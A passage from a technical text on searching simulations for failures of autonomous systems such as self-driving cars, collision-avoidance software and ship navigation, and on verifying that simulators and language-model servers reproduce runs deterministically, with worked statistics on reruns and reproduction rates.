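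A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, but a tester can sometimes explain why it found none. Sitorus and colleagues examined two ship encounters in which none of their search programs caused a collision. In one, the first of the two other ships started too far away to reach the ship under test, and the second was too slow to reach it. Such limits on distance and speed are better evidence of safety than the failed search, but only for collisions with those ships.

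The ranking of failures also depends on the probability model for the disturbances. Some of the ACAS X failures involved a pilot suddenly climbing or descending towards another aircraft. Real pilots receive a traffic alert before the first instruction, which makes such a manoeuvre less likely, but the simulator did not include these alerts. Lee and colleagues concluded that these failures were even rarer than their model predicted.

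Some versions of the method replace the probability with a simpler score, which can change the ranking. Koren and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, $M$, which measures how far a disturbance is from its average in standard deviations, allowing for several dimensions. Their reward at each step was $-\ln(1+M)$. Compare a path with one large disturbance and three average ones to a path with four moderate disturbances:

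| Scoring rule | One step with $M = 4$, three with $M = 0$ | Four steps with $M = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log-density of a normal distribution, $-M^2/2$ (constant omitted) | −8 | −2 |
| Koren and colleagues, $-\ln(1+M)$ | −1.61 | −2.77 |

Under the normal distribution they assumed for the disturbances, the path with four moderate disturbances has a density about 400 times higher than the path with a single large one. Their reward nevertheless ranks the path with the single large disturbance first. A tester who reports a "most likely" failure should therefore state the scoring rule as well as the model.

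Some systems may have no workable probability model. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a self-driving program on a simulated motorway. Their search controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on. A probability model would have to cover 390,625 combinations of actions at every step and account for the way real drivers' choices depend on one another.

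They asked people to label traffic situations as dangerous or safe, trained a neural network on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching situations the network classified as dangerous. They compared this with a reward based only on the distance to the vehicle ahead. In one of two starting set-ups, the median share of improper responses by the car, judged by a formal set of safety rules, rose from 21% with the distance reward to 32% with the network. Developers may learn more about the car's bad decisions from these failures, but the method does not show how likely the failures are.

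### The cost of searching through seeds

The effects of neighbouring seeds are unrelated. With the toy generator, seed 9 shrinks the gap, but seeds 8 and 10 don't change it. Knowing the effect of seed 9 doesn't help the program predict the effect of any other seed. It even has to discover the two-step collision separately as [6, 6], [6, 9], [9, 6] and [9, 9].

Searching over seeds can duplicate work when a test has few possible choices. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) uses the seed-based tree search to plan ageing tests for computer chips. Each seed selects a voltage, a current density, a temperature and a duration. There are only 288 combinations but about 4.3 billion seeds, so the tree can contain many branches for the same test condition. Choosing directly among the 288 combinations would avoid this duplication.

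Elhagrasy and colleagues counted a test as successful if it aged the simulated chip measurably without destroying it. The search's success rate rose from 20% in the first 500 iterations to more than 54% in the last 500. They chose the seed-based method partly because it lets them replay a test exactly. An exact replay has to reproduce the simulated chip's own random properties as well as the test conditions.

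Replay adds computing time because the program must simulate the early steps again each time it tries a change later in a run. To change the last step of a 50-step run, it must first repeat the other 49. Moss and colleagues reduced this time in their flight-planning test by storing the result of each step, which they could do because the software under test ran only after the whole plan was complete. Stored results are not enough for a hidden-state simulator, which must still pass through each step to reach the right state.

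A single seed also determines all the disturbances in a step, so they can't be changed separately. Koren and colleagues tested a crosswalk with two pedestrians, only one of whom was hit. The tree search could not keep a useful movement by one pedestrian and change only the other's. It also had difficulty removing small sensor errors unrelated to the collision.

### Choosing the disturbances directly

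If the simulator accepts disturbance values as inputs, a search program can choose them without using seeds. Koren and colleagues did this with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. At each step, the network produced the mean of a normal distribution, and the program drew the pedestrians' accelerations and the sensor errors from that distribution. Similar disturbances usually have similar effects, so the network can apply what it learns from one disturbance to similar ones.

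They compared it with the seed-based tree search in three set-ups:

| Set-up | Steps, average tree search | Steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian starts 2 m away | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| Pedestrian starts 4 m away | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

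The neural network found failures with better rewards than the tree search did in all three. Part of the gap came from the leftover sensor errors. Setting those to zero improved the tree search's reward for the 2-metre start from −131 to −71, still below the network's.

The evidence on speed is weaker. Koren and colleagues reported that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search, but they had multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the work needed for confidence in the result. Even then, the network used 43% as many steps for the 4-metre start. Without the multiplication, as in the table, the tree search needed far fewer steps in that case. The step counts also measure different things, since the tree search's count stops at the first collision and the network's covers its training.

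This network needed the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians as inputs, so it could not work when the state was fully hidden. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, replaced it with a recurrent network, which has a memory and can use its own earlier disturbances as inputs instead. They also trained one version on a range of starting positions and speeds, so that a tester would not need a new search for each starting condition.

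They divided the range into 32 regions and compared the methods at the centre of each. The general network, trained on the whole range, found collisions at 25 of the 32 centres, compared with 21 for the tree search and 30 for recurrent networks trained separately at each centre. The general network's failures had better rewards on average. It also found a collision somewhere in every region, but that was an easier test because it could try many starting states per region.

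These methods need different kinds of repeatability. Seed-based tree search requires the same seeds to produce exactly the same state, because it identifies each state by its seeds. Koren and Kochenderfer require the same starting state and disturbances to produce the same run, so the search must control every random influence and the system under test must be deterministic. A network that receives the current state can in principle learn despite some remaining randomness, because it averages over many runs. But to replay a failure, a tester must still control that randomness and have a record of the disturbance values the program drew.

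### A trained search program and a changed system

Sitorus and colleagues chose a recurrent network for their ship tests because they wanted a search program they could reuse in new encounters. The network steered two other ships by choosing new waypoints for them. The collision-avoidance system under test could respond to only one threatening ship at a time, which was a known weakness.

After training, the network caused collisions in 68 of 100 encounters. Over five training runs, the recurrent network averaged 66.8% and a similar network without memory averaged 65.2%, so memory made little difference to the average. Each run took more than five days on 64 processor cores. The same 100 encounters were used for training, so these scores do not measure how well the network would do in unfamiliar traffic.

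The researchers then changed the system under test so that it turned left instead of right to avoid a collision. The same network now caused collisions in only 19 encounters because it had learned to exploit right turns, so the drop did not show that the new version was safer. After further training against both versions, the network caused collisions in 55 encounters with each. A tester therefore needs to retrain the search program before using it to compare a changed system with the original.

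### Starting from failures in a cheaper simulator

Detailed simulators can be too slow for a search that needs tens of thousands of steps. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search a cheap, simplified simulator and then use the failure as a guide in the detailed one. They do this with the backward algorithm, which trains a network from the end of a recorded run towards its beginning:

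1. Replay the disturbances from the cheap simulator in the detailed one and record the states along the way. This run may not end in a failure.
2. Start training runs ten steps before the end of the recording, where a failure should be only a few steps away.
3. When training produces a failure, move the starting point back four steps and continue.
4. If training finds no failure from five starting points in a row, reject the original failure as a probable error of the cheap simulator.

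They tested this on a crosswalk with several differences between the cheap and detailed simulators. The last three columns count steps in the detailed simulator:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Steps in the cheap simulator | Direct search | Backward algorithm, new network | Backward algorithm, network from the cheap simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
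| State values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter for noisy measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| Much simpler perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The backward algorithm always needed fewer steps in the detailed simulator, although the total number of steps was sometimes higher. Reusing the network from the less detailed simulator was fastest in these tests. In other trials, the reused network found no failure where a new network did, possibly because it no longer varied its disturbances enough.

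Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer also tried the method in DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator made by Nvidia. It found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days. The car used the same simple driving model as in the other tests, and that model was known to ignore pedestrians until they entered the road, so the trial gives little evidence of how well the method finds faults in a full driving system.

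The backward algorithm must be able to start a run from the middle of a recording. This is easy if the simulator can save and restore its complete state. Otherwise, the program has to replay the recorded disturbances from the beginning, which requires the detailed simulator to be deterministic and reduces the computation saved.

Starting from a known failure also narrows the search, which could miss faults in the detailed simulator that have no counterpart in the less detailed one. For this reason, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer warn against using the method to estimate the total probability of failure.

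## Checking whether the same seed gives the same run

Seed-based tree search and failure replay both depend on the same seeds always producing the same run. Testers have to check this with their own machine, software and scenarios, even if the simulator is documented to behave this way.

The check tests for unintended nondeterminism, variation between runs that remains after the tester has fixed every seed and setting. Gusts of wind and other drivers' moves don't count, because the seed controls them.

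### The procedure

1. Fix the starting state, the seeds, the time step, the software versions and the machine, and write them all down. Start every repeat from a freshly loaded simulator.
2. At each step, save the state of every moving object, the observation that the system under test received, the action it chose and the random numbers that the simulator drew. Save them at full precision, since a record rounded to the nearest centimetre hides smaller differences.
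3. Run the simulation twice and compare the two records entry by entry, in the order in which the program produced them, until an entry differs.
4. Use that first difference to decide whether the simulator or the system under test caused it.
5. Remove the suspected cause and compare again. Once two records match completely, repeat the run many more times.

A fresh start matters because a simulator may carry something over from the previous run. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran scenarios in MetaDrive one after another, as its guidelines advised, and found that the simulator did not initialize properly between them. Re-initializing it before each scenario fixed the problem.

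### Reading the first difference

In a later study, Osikowicz and colleagues arranged each run's record as alternating observations and actions, starting with an observation. Odd-numbered entries are therefore observations from the simulator, and even-numbered entries are actions from the driving system. (The preprint also gives a general rule with odd and even swapped, which contradicts this order and its own results.) If the first observation differs between two runs, the simulator did not start them in the same way. If a later observation differs after identical observations and actions, something went wrong in the simulator during the run. If an action differs after identical observations, the cause is in the driving system.

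Saving the random numbers narrows the cause further. In the gap example with six pedestrians, all the random numbers came from one generator with seed 9. Suppose that in one of two repeats, a background task happens to draw an extra number during the first step:

| Entry | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, observed gap | 2 | 2 |
| Step 1, braking command | Light | Light |
| Step 1, random number for the gap | 0 (shrink) | 0 (shrink) |
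| Step 2, observed gap | 1 | 1 |
| Step 2, braking command | Hard | Hard |
| Step 2, random number for the gap | 1 (shrink) | 8 (stay) |
| Final gap after step 2 | 0, collision | 1 |

The tester can tell from the random numbers to look for code that draws from the generator between the two steps. Without those numbers, the first visible difference would be the final gap, and the tester might suspect the physics.

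The first difference identifies only the earliest cause. If the first observation already differs, the driving system receives different inputs from then on, and the tester cannot tell from these records whether it would have repeated its actions given the same inputs. To find out, the tester can feed it the same recorded observations twice and compare the commands.

The observations may also miss a difference in the physical state, or differ when the physical state is the same, so it is best to compare the physical state and the sensor data separately. A car hidden behind a building can be in a different place in one run without any sensor detecting the difference until the car comes into view. Two camera images can differ because the graphics software loaded a wall's surface texture later in one run, even if every vehicle is in exactly the same position.

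### Time steps, clocks and messages

A variable time step can change how many random numbers a run uses. Three simulated seconds might take 60 steps of 0.05 seconds on an idle machine but 50 steps of 0.06 seconds on a busy one. A simulator that draws one disturbance per step would then use 50 random numbers instead of 60 and apply them at different moments, so the same seed would produce different events. A fixed time step prevents this, although a planner with a deadline in real seconds can still behave differently on a busy machine.

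If the simulator doesn't wait for messages from the system under test, a braking command may take effect one step later in one run than in another. At 10 metres per second and 0.05 seconds per step, the car travels an extra half metre before it starts to brake. According to CARLA's documentation, images from its simulated cameras usually arrive a couple of steps late, so a program that takes the newest image may use a different one in each run. The program has to wait for the image from the current step.

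### Threads

A simulator usually divides its work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time. The operating system decides when each thread gets a processor core, so it can change the order in which threads draw random numbers or update the same object.

Other programs on the machine can change that order. Chance and colleagues ran CARLA alongside programs that kept the processors about 75% busy. Giving CARLA a higher priority than those programs reduced the variation between runs considerably, but it stayed above the level they measured without the extra load. Tying the simulator and the test script to single cores reduced the variation by only about 2%.

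### Why rounding alone is repeatable

Computers store most decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each calculation. The same program on the same hardware, with the same configuration, makes the same rounding errors every time if it performs the operations in the same order. Testers often blame rounding for differences between runs, which Chance and colleagues call a misconception.

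The order matters because rounding after each addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add two corrections of 4 millimetres to a distance of 1,230 millimetres:

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \to 1230 + 4 \to 1230$$
$$1230 + (4 + 4) \to 1230 + 8 \to 1240$$

Doing the same arithmetic operations in the same order gives the same answer every time. Runs differ only if something changes the order, such as threads finishing at different times, a different compiler setting or a move from the CPU to a GPU.

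Real simulators keep about 7 or 16 digits, so the initial difference is tiny, but it can grow. A difference of 10⁻¹³ metres that doubled at every step would exceed a centimetre after 37 steps, which is less than two seconds at 20 steps per second. Growth that fast is unusual in ordinary driving, but a collision or a driver's choice between two lanes can make a tiny difference large at once.

### Graphics processors

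A graphics processor divides a long sum among many cores. In some programs, each core adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition changes from run to run. Most operations in modern neural networks avoid this by combining the parts in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes a test that multiplies the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and gets exactly the same result each time. Parallel hardware can therefore give fully repeatable results, depending on the operations the program uses.

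Whether the same seed gives the same run also depends on the physics being simulated. Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism* states that its simulator gives identical results for rigid bodies and jointed robots on the same hardware and software version, but this isn't guaranteed for cloth or soft objects. With the standard renderer, reproducible camera images require a separate setting. The documentation also advises randomizing properties such as friction only before a run begins, because changing them during the run can alter the order of operations on the graphics processor.

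### Rarer causes

CARLA plans pedestrians' paths with A*, an algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising route found so far. When two routes are equally promising, the program needs a rule for choosing between them. According to Chance and colleagues, the choice is repeatable if the rule is fixed, but an unnoticed change elsewhere in the software can alter the order in which the program stores the routes, and therefore the pedestrian's path.

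Faulty memory can also flip a single bit. Servers often have memory that corrects such errors, but ordinary desktop computers usually don't. The risk in one run is very small, but it adds up over test campaigns, which can last thousands of hours. Chance and colleagues ran standard memory tests before their experiments to rule out faulty hardware.

For most of these causes, there is a simple experiment that can confirm or weaken a suspicion:

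| Suspected cause | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Variable time step | Compare the length of every step in the two records |
| Real-time clock | Slow the machine down deliberately and see whether decisions change |
| Late messages | Record the step at which each command takes effect |
| Threads | Run everything on one core, if the simulator allows it |
| Order of additions | See whether the first difference is only in the last few digits |
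| Graphics processor | Turn off the cameras or use the main processor, and compare again |
| Faulty memory | Run a memory test, then repeat the run on another machine of the same model |

Changing only one thing at a time is useful, because a tester who fixes the time step and removes the cameras together won't know which change mattered.

### Six scenarios in an early version of CARLA

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA 0.9.6, which is now several years old. They used a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds and made the simulator wait for the test program at every step. The tests included no driving system, and cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes through a T-junction, so almost all the variation had to come from the simulator or the machine.

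They repeated six scenarios 1,000 times each and recorded the position of every car and pedestrian every 0.1 seconds. They then calculated the standard deviation of each position across the repeats at each moment, and reported the largest value for each scenario. They accepted a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre. A tolerance of 1 metre would be too coarse to tell a collision from a near miss, while one of 10⁻¹² metres would flag harmless rounding differences.

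| Scenario | Largest deviation, all results | Largest deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars, collision | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, collision | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |
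| Two pedestrians, collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The results stayed within tolerance only when machine load was at most about 75% and data from after a collision were excluded. In the scenario where a car hit a pedestrian, the other car wasn't involved in the collision, but its path began to vary between runs about five seconds later. A tester who continues a run after a collision therefore can't rely on even distant traffic to repeat, which is one more reason to end runs at the first collision.

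The load limit matters to anyone who runs many simulations at once to save time. A check may succeed on an idle computer even if runs may differ when every core is busy, so the check should use the same load as the search. The 75% figure comes from one desktop computer and one old version of CARLA, so testers have to find their own limit.

Chance and colleagues also tried the options for greater determinism in Unreal Engine, the game engine on which CARLA runs. None of them made a significant difference in their preliminary tests, so repeatability still has to be measured when such options are turned on.

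### How many times to repeat the run

In early tests, 997 of 1,000 repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, while the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. If 0.3% of runs deviate, the chance of seeing no deviation in 100 repeats is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%. A tester who stopped at 100 would probably have concluded that the simulator was deterministic.

The table shows how much a series of perfect matches can establish. The second column gives the largest share of deviating runs that is still compatible with the matches at 95% confidence:

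| Matching repeats | Deviating runs could still be as common as | Chance of missing a 0.3% problem |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 100 | 3% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the repeats are independent. If deviations occur only when the computer starts a backup at midnight, you won't see them in 1,000 repeats run in one afternoon.

Chance and colleagues recommend increasing the number of repeats tenfold at a time until the tester is confident that the largest deviation stays within tolerance. They use the largest value because an average would hide rare errors, but their measure is a standard deviation across runs, which also dilutes them. If three runs in 1,000 end up 10 centimetres from the rest, the standard deviation is only about 0.55 centimetres, comfortably within the tolerance. The 0.98 centimetres in the table could come from a single run that was 31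 centimetres from the rest.

A tester who wants to know whether any run broke the tolerance should also calculate each run's distance from a reference run and report the largest. Adding repeats can't reduce this maximum.

### Repeating runs with a driving system

Osikowicz and colleagues tested CARLA 0.9.15 and MetaDrive with a driving system controlling a car. In CARLA they used TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera images and lidar data into driving commands, and ran it on 220 benchmark scenarios. Each scenario was a route of about 150 metres with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. In MetaDrive they used a much smaller network that came with the simulator, and ran it on randomly generated roads.

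To measure how far two runs had drifted apart, they treated each entry in the records as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine of the angle between the corresponding lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. They rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied the results for all the entries:

$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{2n} \frac{\cos(e_k, e'_k) + 1}{2}$$

Here $e_k$ and $e'_k$ are the $k$-th entries of the two records, and $n$ is the number of steps, each with an observation and an action. Identical runs have a similarity of 1. In CARLA the average similarity fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds, while in MetaDrive it was still 95.4% after 120 seconds.

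Small differences can produce a similarity of 10%, because the score is a product over all entries. Twelve seconds contain 240 steps and 480 entries, and if every entry were 99.5% similar, the product would be only 9%. The MetaDrive average of 95.4%, in contrast, can make divergence look smaller than it was. Only 71 of the 1,500 MetaDrive scenarios diverged, and the rest repeated exactly. If the average covers all 1,500, the identical runs account for nearly all of it and the other 71 had an average similarity of about 3%, so those runs may have drifted far apart.

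The cosine can also miss a difference because it ignores the length of the vectors. If the car is neither braking nor steering, actions with throttles of 0.2 and 0.4 point in the same direction and count as identical. Comparing the stored numbers directly is simpler and more reliable for finding the first difference.

All 220 CARLA scenarios diverged within about 0.6 simulated seconds, 217 of them within the first three observations. The other three first differed at the ninth action, the tenth observation and the twelfth observation, respectively. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario, and that fixing this could make many more runs reproducible.

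Some of those early differences may have been harmless. The CARLA observations included camera images as well as lidar, speed and position data, so a slightly different shade in one image would count as a divergence. This could not happen in MetaDrive, where the observations contained only lidar data.

In MetaDrive, 58 of the 71 divergences began in the first or second observation and 9 in the first or second action. The other four began in later observations, and the researchers could not identify why. The earlier study had found MetaDrive fully deterministic in 200 scenarios. If 71 in 1,500 is the normal rate, 200 scenarios should contain about nine divergences, so the earlier study is unlikely to have found none by chance. Something in the software or the way the researchers recorded the runs probably changed between the studies.

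### From different records to different verdicts

A flaky scenario is one whose result changes between repeated runs although the tester has changed nothing. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each scenario ten times and called it flaky if the number of violations of any safety requirement changed:

| | CARLA 0.9.15 | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | TransFuser++ | Small built-in network |
| Scenarios with different records | 220 of 220 | 71 of 1,500 |
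| Flaky scenarios over ten runs | 96 of 220 (43.6%) | 3 of 1,000 (0.3%) |

The simulators can't be compared fairly here because the driving systems, roads, events and safety requirements all differed. A driving system that reacts strongly to small changes in a camera image could make any simulator look less repeatable, and a benchmark with many near-collisions will have more results that can change between runs.

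One CARLA scenario on a three-lane motorway produced six different results in ten runs. In one replay, a car in the next lane accelerated past the car under test, cut in front of it and caused a severe collision. In another, the other car was still behind when it changed lanes, and the car under test recovered from a lighter collision and finished its route. The researchers suspect that the other car's path differed slightly at first and the difference then grew.

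Their definition of flaky is broader than a change between pass and fail. A scenario with one collision in one run and two in another counts as flaky, even if the requirement is to have none and both runs fail. The share of CARLA scenarios whose pass-or-fail result changed could therefore be lower than 43.6%. But ten runs miss some flaky scenarios. If a scenario has an unusual result in one run out of 20, all ten runs will agree about 60% of the time.

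A verdict can change even when the driving looks the same. The earlier study used CARLA 0.9.10.1 and found 40 of 128 scenarios flaky. In the worst of them, a software bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but the simulator reported between zero and five collisions. The researchers suspected a fault in the collision sensor, which could report several collisions in one step. Repeating a run therefore tests both the physics and the software that decides the verdict.

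### Newer versions of CARLA

CARLA's developers worked on determinism between the versions used in these studies. CARLA (2020) announced a fully deterministic mode for background traffic in version 0.9.11. *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* (corkyw10, 2021) stated that collisions were now fully deterministic under the right settings, including synchronous mode and a fixed time step. The deviations that Chance and colleagues measured in version 0.9.6 may therefore be out of date.

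The newer claim doesn't necessarily contradict the results for version 0.9.15, because it concerns physics and collisions under particular conditions, while Osikowicz and colleagues compared all the output of a full driving benchmark, including images. So a tester can't infer from the announcement that a benchmark will repeat.

CARLA 0.10.0 moved from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5 (*release 0.10.0*, 2024) and replaced the PhysX physics engine with Chaos (*github carla-simulator/carla 0.10.0*). Measurements on the 0.9 series may therefore not hold for this version.

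The older series has continued alongside it. In *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, MattRoweEAIF (2025) announced version 0.9.16, which still uses Unreal Engine 4.26. According to CARLA's *Releases*, this version fixed a fault that attached the wrong frame number and time to camera images. With earlier versions, a tester who matched images by frame number could have compared two different moments and reported a difference that didn't exist.

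### How much determinism is enough

In CARLA, 124 of the 220 scenarios gave the same violation counts in all ten runs, although none of them repeated exactly. For those scenarios, a tester who needs only a repeatable verdict doesn't need identical records.

Small variations between repeats are more likely to change the verdict when the miss distance is small. A few centimetres of variation won't matter if a car stays 2 metres away from everything, but they might if it misses a pedestrian by 3 centimetres. It therefore makes sense to compare how much the miss distance varies between repeats with the miss distance itself. A search for failures pushes runs towards the boundary between a miss and a collision, so their verdicts may be less stable than those of ordinary benchmark scenarios.

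How much the results vary between runs also depends on the type of requirement. Among the 96 flaky CARLA scenarios, the counts for collisions with vehicles and for driving too slowly varied far more than the others. The count of stop-sign violations never changed, and the count of red-light violations hardly did. A benchmark could therefore give dependable results on traffic lights but not on collisions.

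Debugging needs repeated runs to match in more than their verdict, and seed-based tree search needs the closest match. Even a tolerance of 1 centimetre is in principle too loose for tree search, because two states that far apart can lead to different outcomes later.

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest testing at least 30 scenarios ten times each before an experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. This is a sensible way to find a common problem like CARLA's, but the 74% figure shows that it can't confirm a simulator is deterministic. Anyone who relies on exact replay should therefore repeat a few important runs hundreds of times.

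### Systems that contain large neural networks

A system under test may send its observations to a large neural network on a shared server, such as a language model that chooses a robot's next task. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token, and the server normally picks one at random according to the scores. With the "temperature" setting at 0, the server always picks the token with the highest score, so there is no random choice to seed.

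A language model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". If a language model directs a robot, a one-word difference could change the robot's task.

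The same seed can give different runs when the load on the server changes. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the graphics processor divides its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. With one request, the processor splits the sum between two groups of cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there are enough sums to keep both groups busy, so each group computes whole sums, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Rounding can make the two results differ slightly, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores.

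The server may be deterministic, in the sense that the same set of requests always gives the same answers. But a tester controls only one of those requests, and other users send the rest.

The same thing could happen in a tester's own laboratory. Suppose 32 simulations run in parallel and send their camera images to one copy of a driving network. When one run ends in a collision, the batch shrinks to 31 images, which may change the last digits of the commands in the other simulations. A tester can avoid this by giving each simulation its own copy of the network, or by replacing the missing image with a dummy so that the batch stays the same size.

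Thinking Machines Lab replaced the operations that depended on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The method is slower. A test on a smaller model took 42 seconds with an improved version of it and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, based on this work, for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

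Later studies found larger slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues report that such methods can reduce the number of tokens a server produces per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a server with 11 requests slowed from 931 tokens per second to about 415 when only one request needed a deterministic answer, because every request had to use the slower operations. Zhao and colleagues reduce the slowdown by processing each new prompt alone and then padding every batch to the same size, which lets them keep most of the faster operations.

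A deterministic mode also needs checking. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a server deterministic if the same prompt and the same random starting state always give exactly the same scores, whatever else the server is doing. They varied the batch size, the way the server split up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. The special mode of vLLM, another popular program, gave identical scores in all 784 comparisons for one model. For another model, with one of the two versions of the attention code, the scores matched in only 193 of the 296 comparisons that varied the batch, and in none of the 90 that split the prompt differently. Different scores don't always lead to different words, so the answers may have varied less than the scores did. Qin and colleagues' own server gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

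A successful check applies only to the set-up tested. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover changes in hardware, software version, number format or the number of processors that share a model. A tester who uses a commercial service usually can't hold any of these constant, and may have to store the model's answers and reuse them in a replay.

When a tester runs the model privately, the simplest solution is often to send one request at a time to a freshly started server. This makes failures easier to reproduce, but it can also hide them. If the finished robot will depend on a busy shared server, the model's answers will vary in use, and tests on an idle server will cover only one of the conditions it will meet. In that case, the tester should treat server load as one of the disturbances, vary it deliberately, and record it with each run.

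## Judging failures when repeated runs differ

In a deterministic simulator, each seed either fails or passes. When repeated runs of one seed can end differently, a tester has to give the seed a failure probability instead, which is easy to confuse with the failure probability of the whole test.

### Two probabilities

The failure probability is the share of runs that fail when every run gets a new random seed. It measures how often winds, sensor errors and other factors lead to a failure in the modelled world. The reproduction rate is the share of repeated runs in which a recorded failure occurs again under the same seed. It shows how consistently the test equipment (the simulator, the computer and the software that connects them) reproduces that failure.

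The gap example's failure probability of 3.9% is compatible with very different reproduction rates. In a deterministic simulator, about 4% of seeds give a collision every time they are run, and the others never do. If the simulator ignored its seed, every seed would give a collision in about 3.9% of its runs. Running new seeds once each would give the same expected failure rate in both cases, but in the second case, replaying a seed that had given a collision would give another only about 3.9% of the time.

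Let $q$ be the probability that a run with a given seed fails, and let $E$ denote the average over all seeds. Two runs of the same seed both fail with probability $q^2$, so

$$\text{failure probability} = E[q], \qquad \text{average reproduction rate} = \frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]}.$$

A tester can estimate both by running many seeds twice. Suppose the collision sensor in the gap example has an intermittent fault. It misses one collision in ten, and at the end of 1% of safe runs it reports a collision that did not happen. Two runs of each of 1,000 seeds would give about these results:

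| Reported result | Seeds |
|---|---|
| Collision in both runs | 32 |
| Collision in one run | 26 |
| Collision in neither run | 942 |

There were 90 collisions in 2,000 runs, a failure probability of 4.5%. In 64 of those 90 cases, the other run with the same seed also had a collision, so the average reproduction rate is 71%.

The sensor fault raised the failure probability from 3.9% to 4.5%, and more runs would not remove that error. The 71% recurrence rate is an average over real collisions, which recur in 90% of repeats, and false ones, which recur in 1%. To judge a particular failure, the tester has to rerun that failure's seed.

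For the failure probability alone, new seeds are worth more than repeats. With $m$ seeds and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{m} + \frac{E[q(1-q)]}{mk}.$$

Repeating a seed reduces only the second term. Running 10 seeds 100 times each in a nearly deterministic simulator gives 1,000 results but hardly more information than running each seed once.

The reproduction rate describes the test equipment only if the seeds also fix the random choices of the system under test. Valle and colleagues tested an elevator dispatcher that uses a genetic algorithm, a randomized search, to decide which elevator answers each call. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from the dispatcher and would also affect passengers in a real building. A failure that recurred in 20% of repeated runs of the same situation would be a 20% risk in that situation and should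 not be dismissed as a fault in the test.

### The arithmetic of reruns

If a failure has a reproduction rate of $r$, the chance that $n$ independent reruns all miss it is $(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it again, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

With a rate of 20% this gives 13.4, so 14 reruns.

| Reproduction rate | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again |
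|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Repeated runs can all agree even when a scenario's results vary. If a share $d$ of runs gives a different result, the same formula gives a probability of $(1-d)^{10}$ that ten runs all agree, which falls below 5% only when $d$ exceeds about 26%. A scenario that passes ten times may therefore still fail in a quarter of its runs.

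Estimating the failure rate takes more runs than reproducing the failure once. Four failures in 10 reruns give a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74% for the rate, and 40 failures in 100 narrow it to 30% to 50%.

Even one rerun can be very informative, though. With the faulty sensor, about 79% of reported collisions are real. If the sensor reports a collision again on the first rerun, the probability that the collision is real rises to 99.7%, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 27%.

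The same arithmetic applies to testing a repair. If the failure recurred in 20% of runs, the new controller has to pass 14 replays in a row before the tester can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the failure rate is still 20%.

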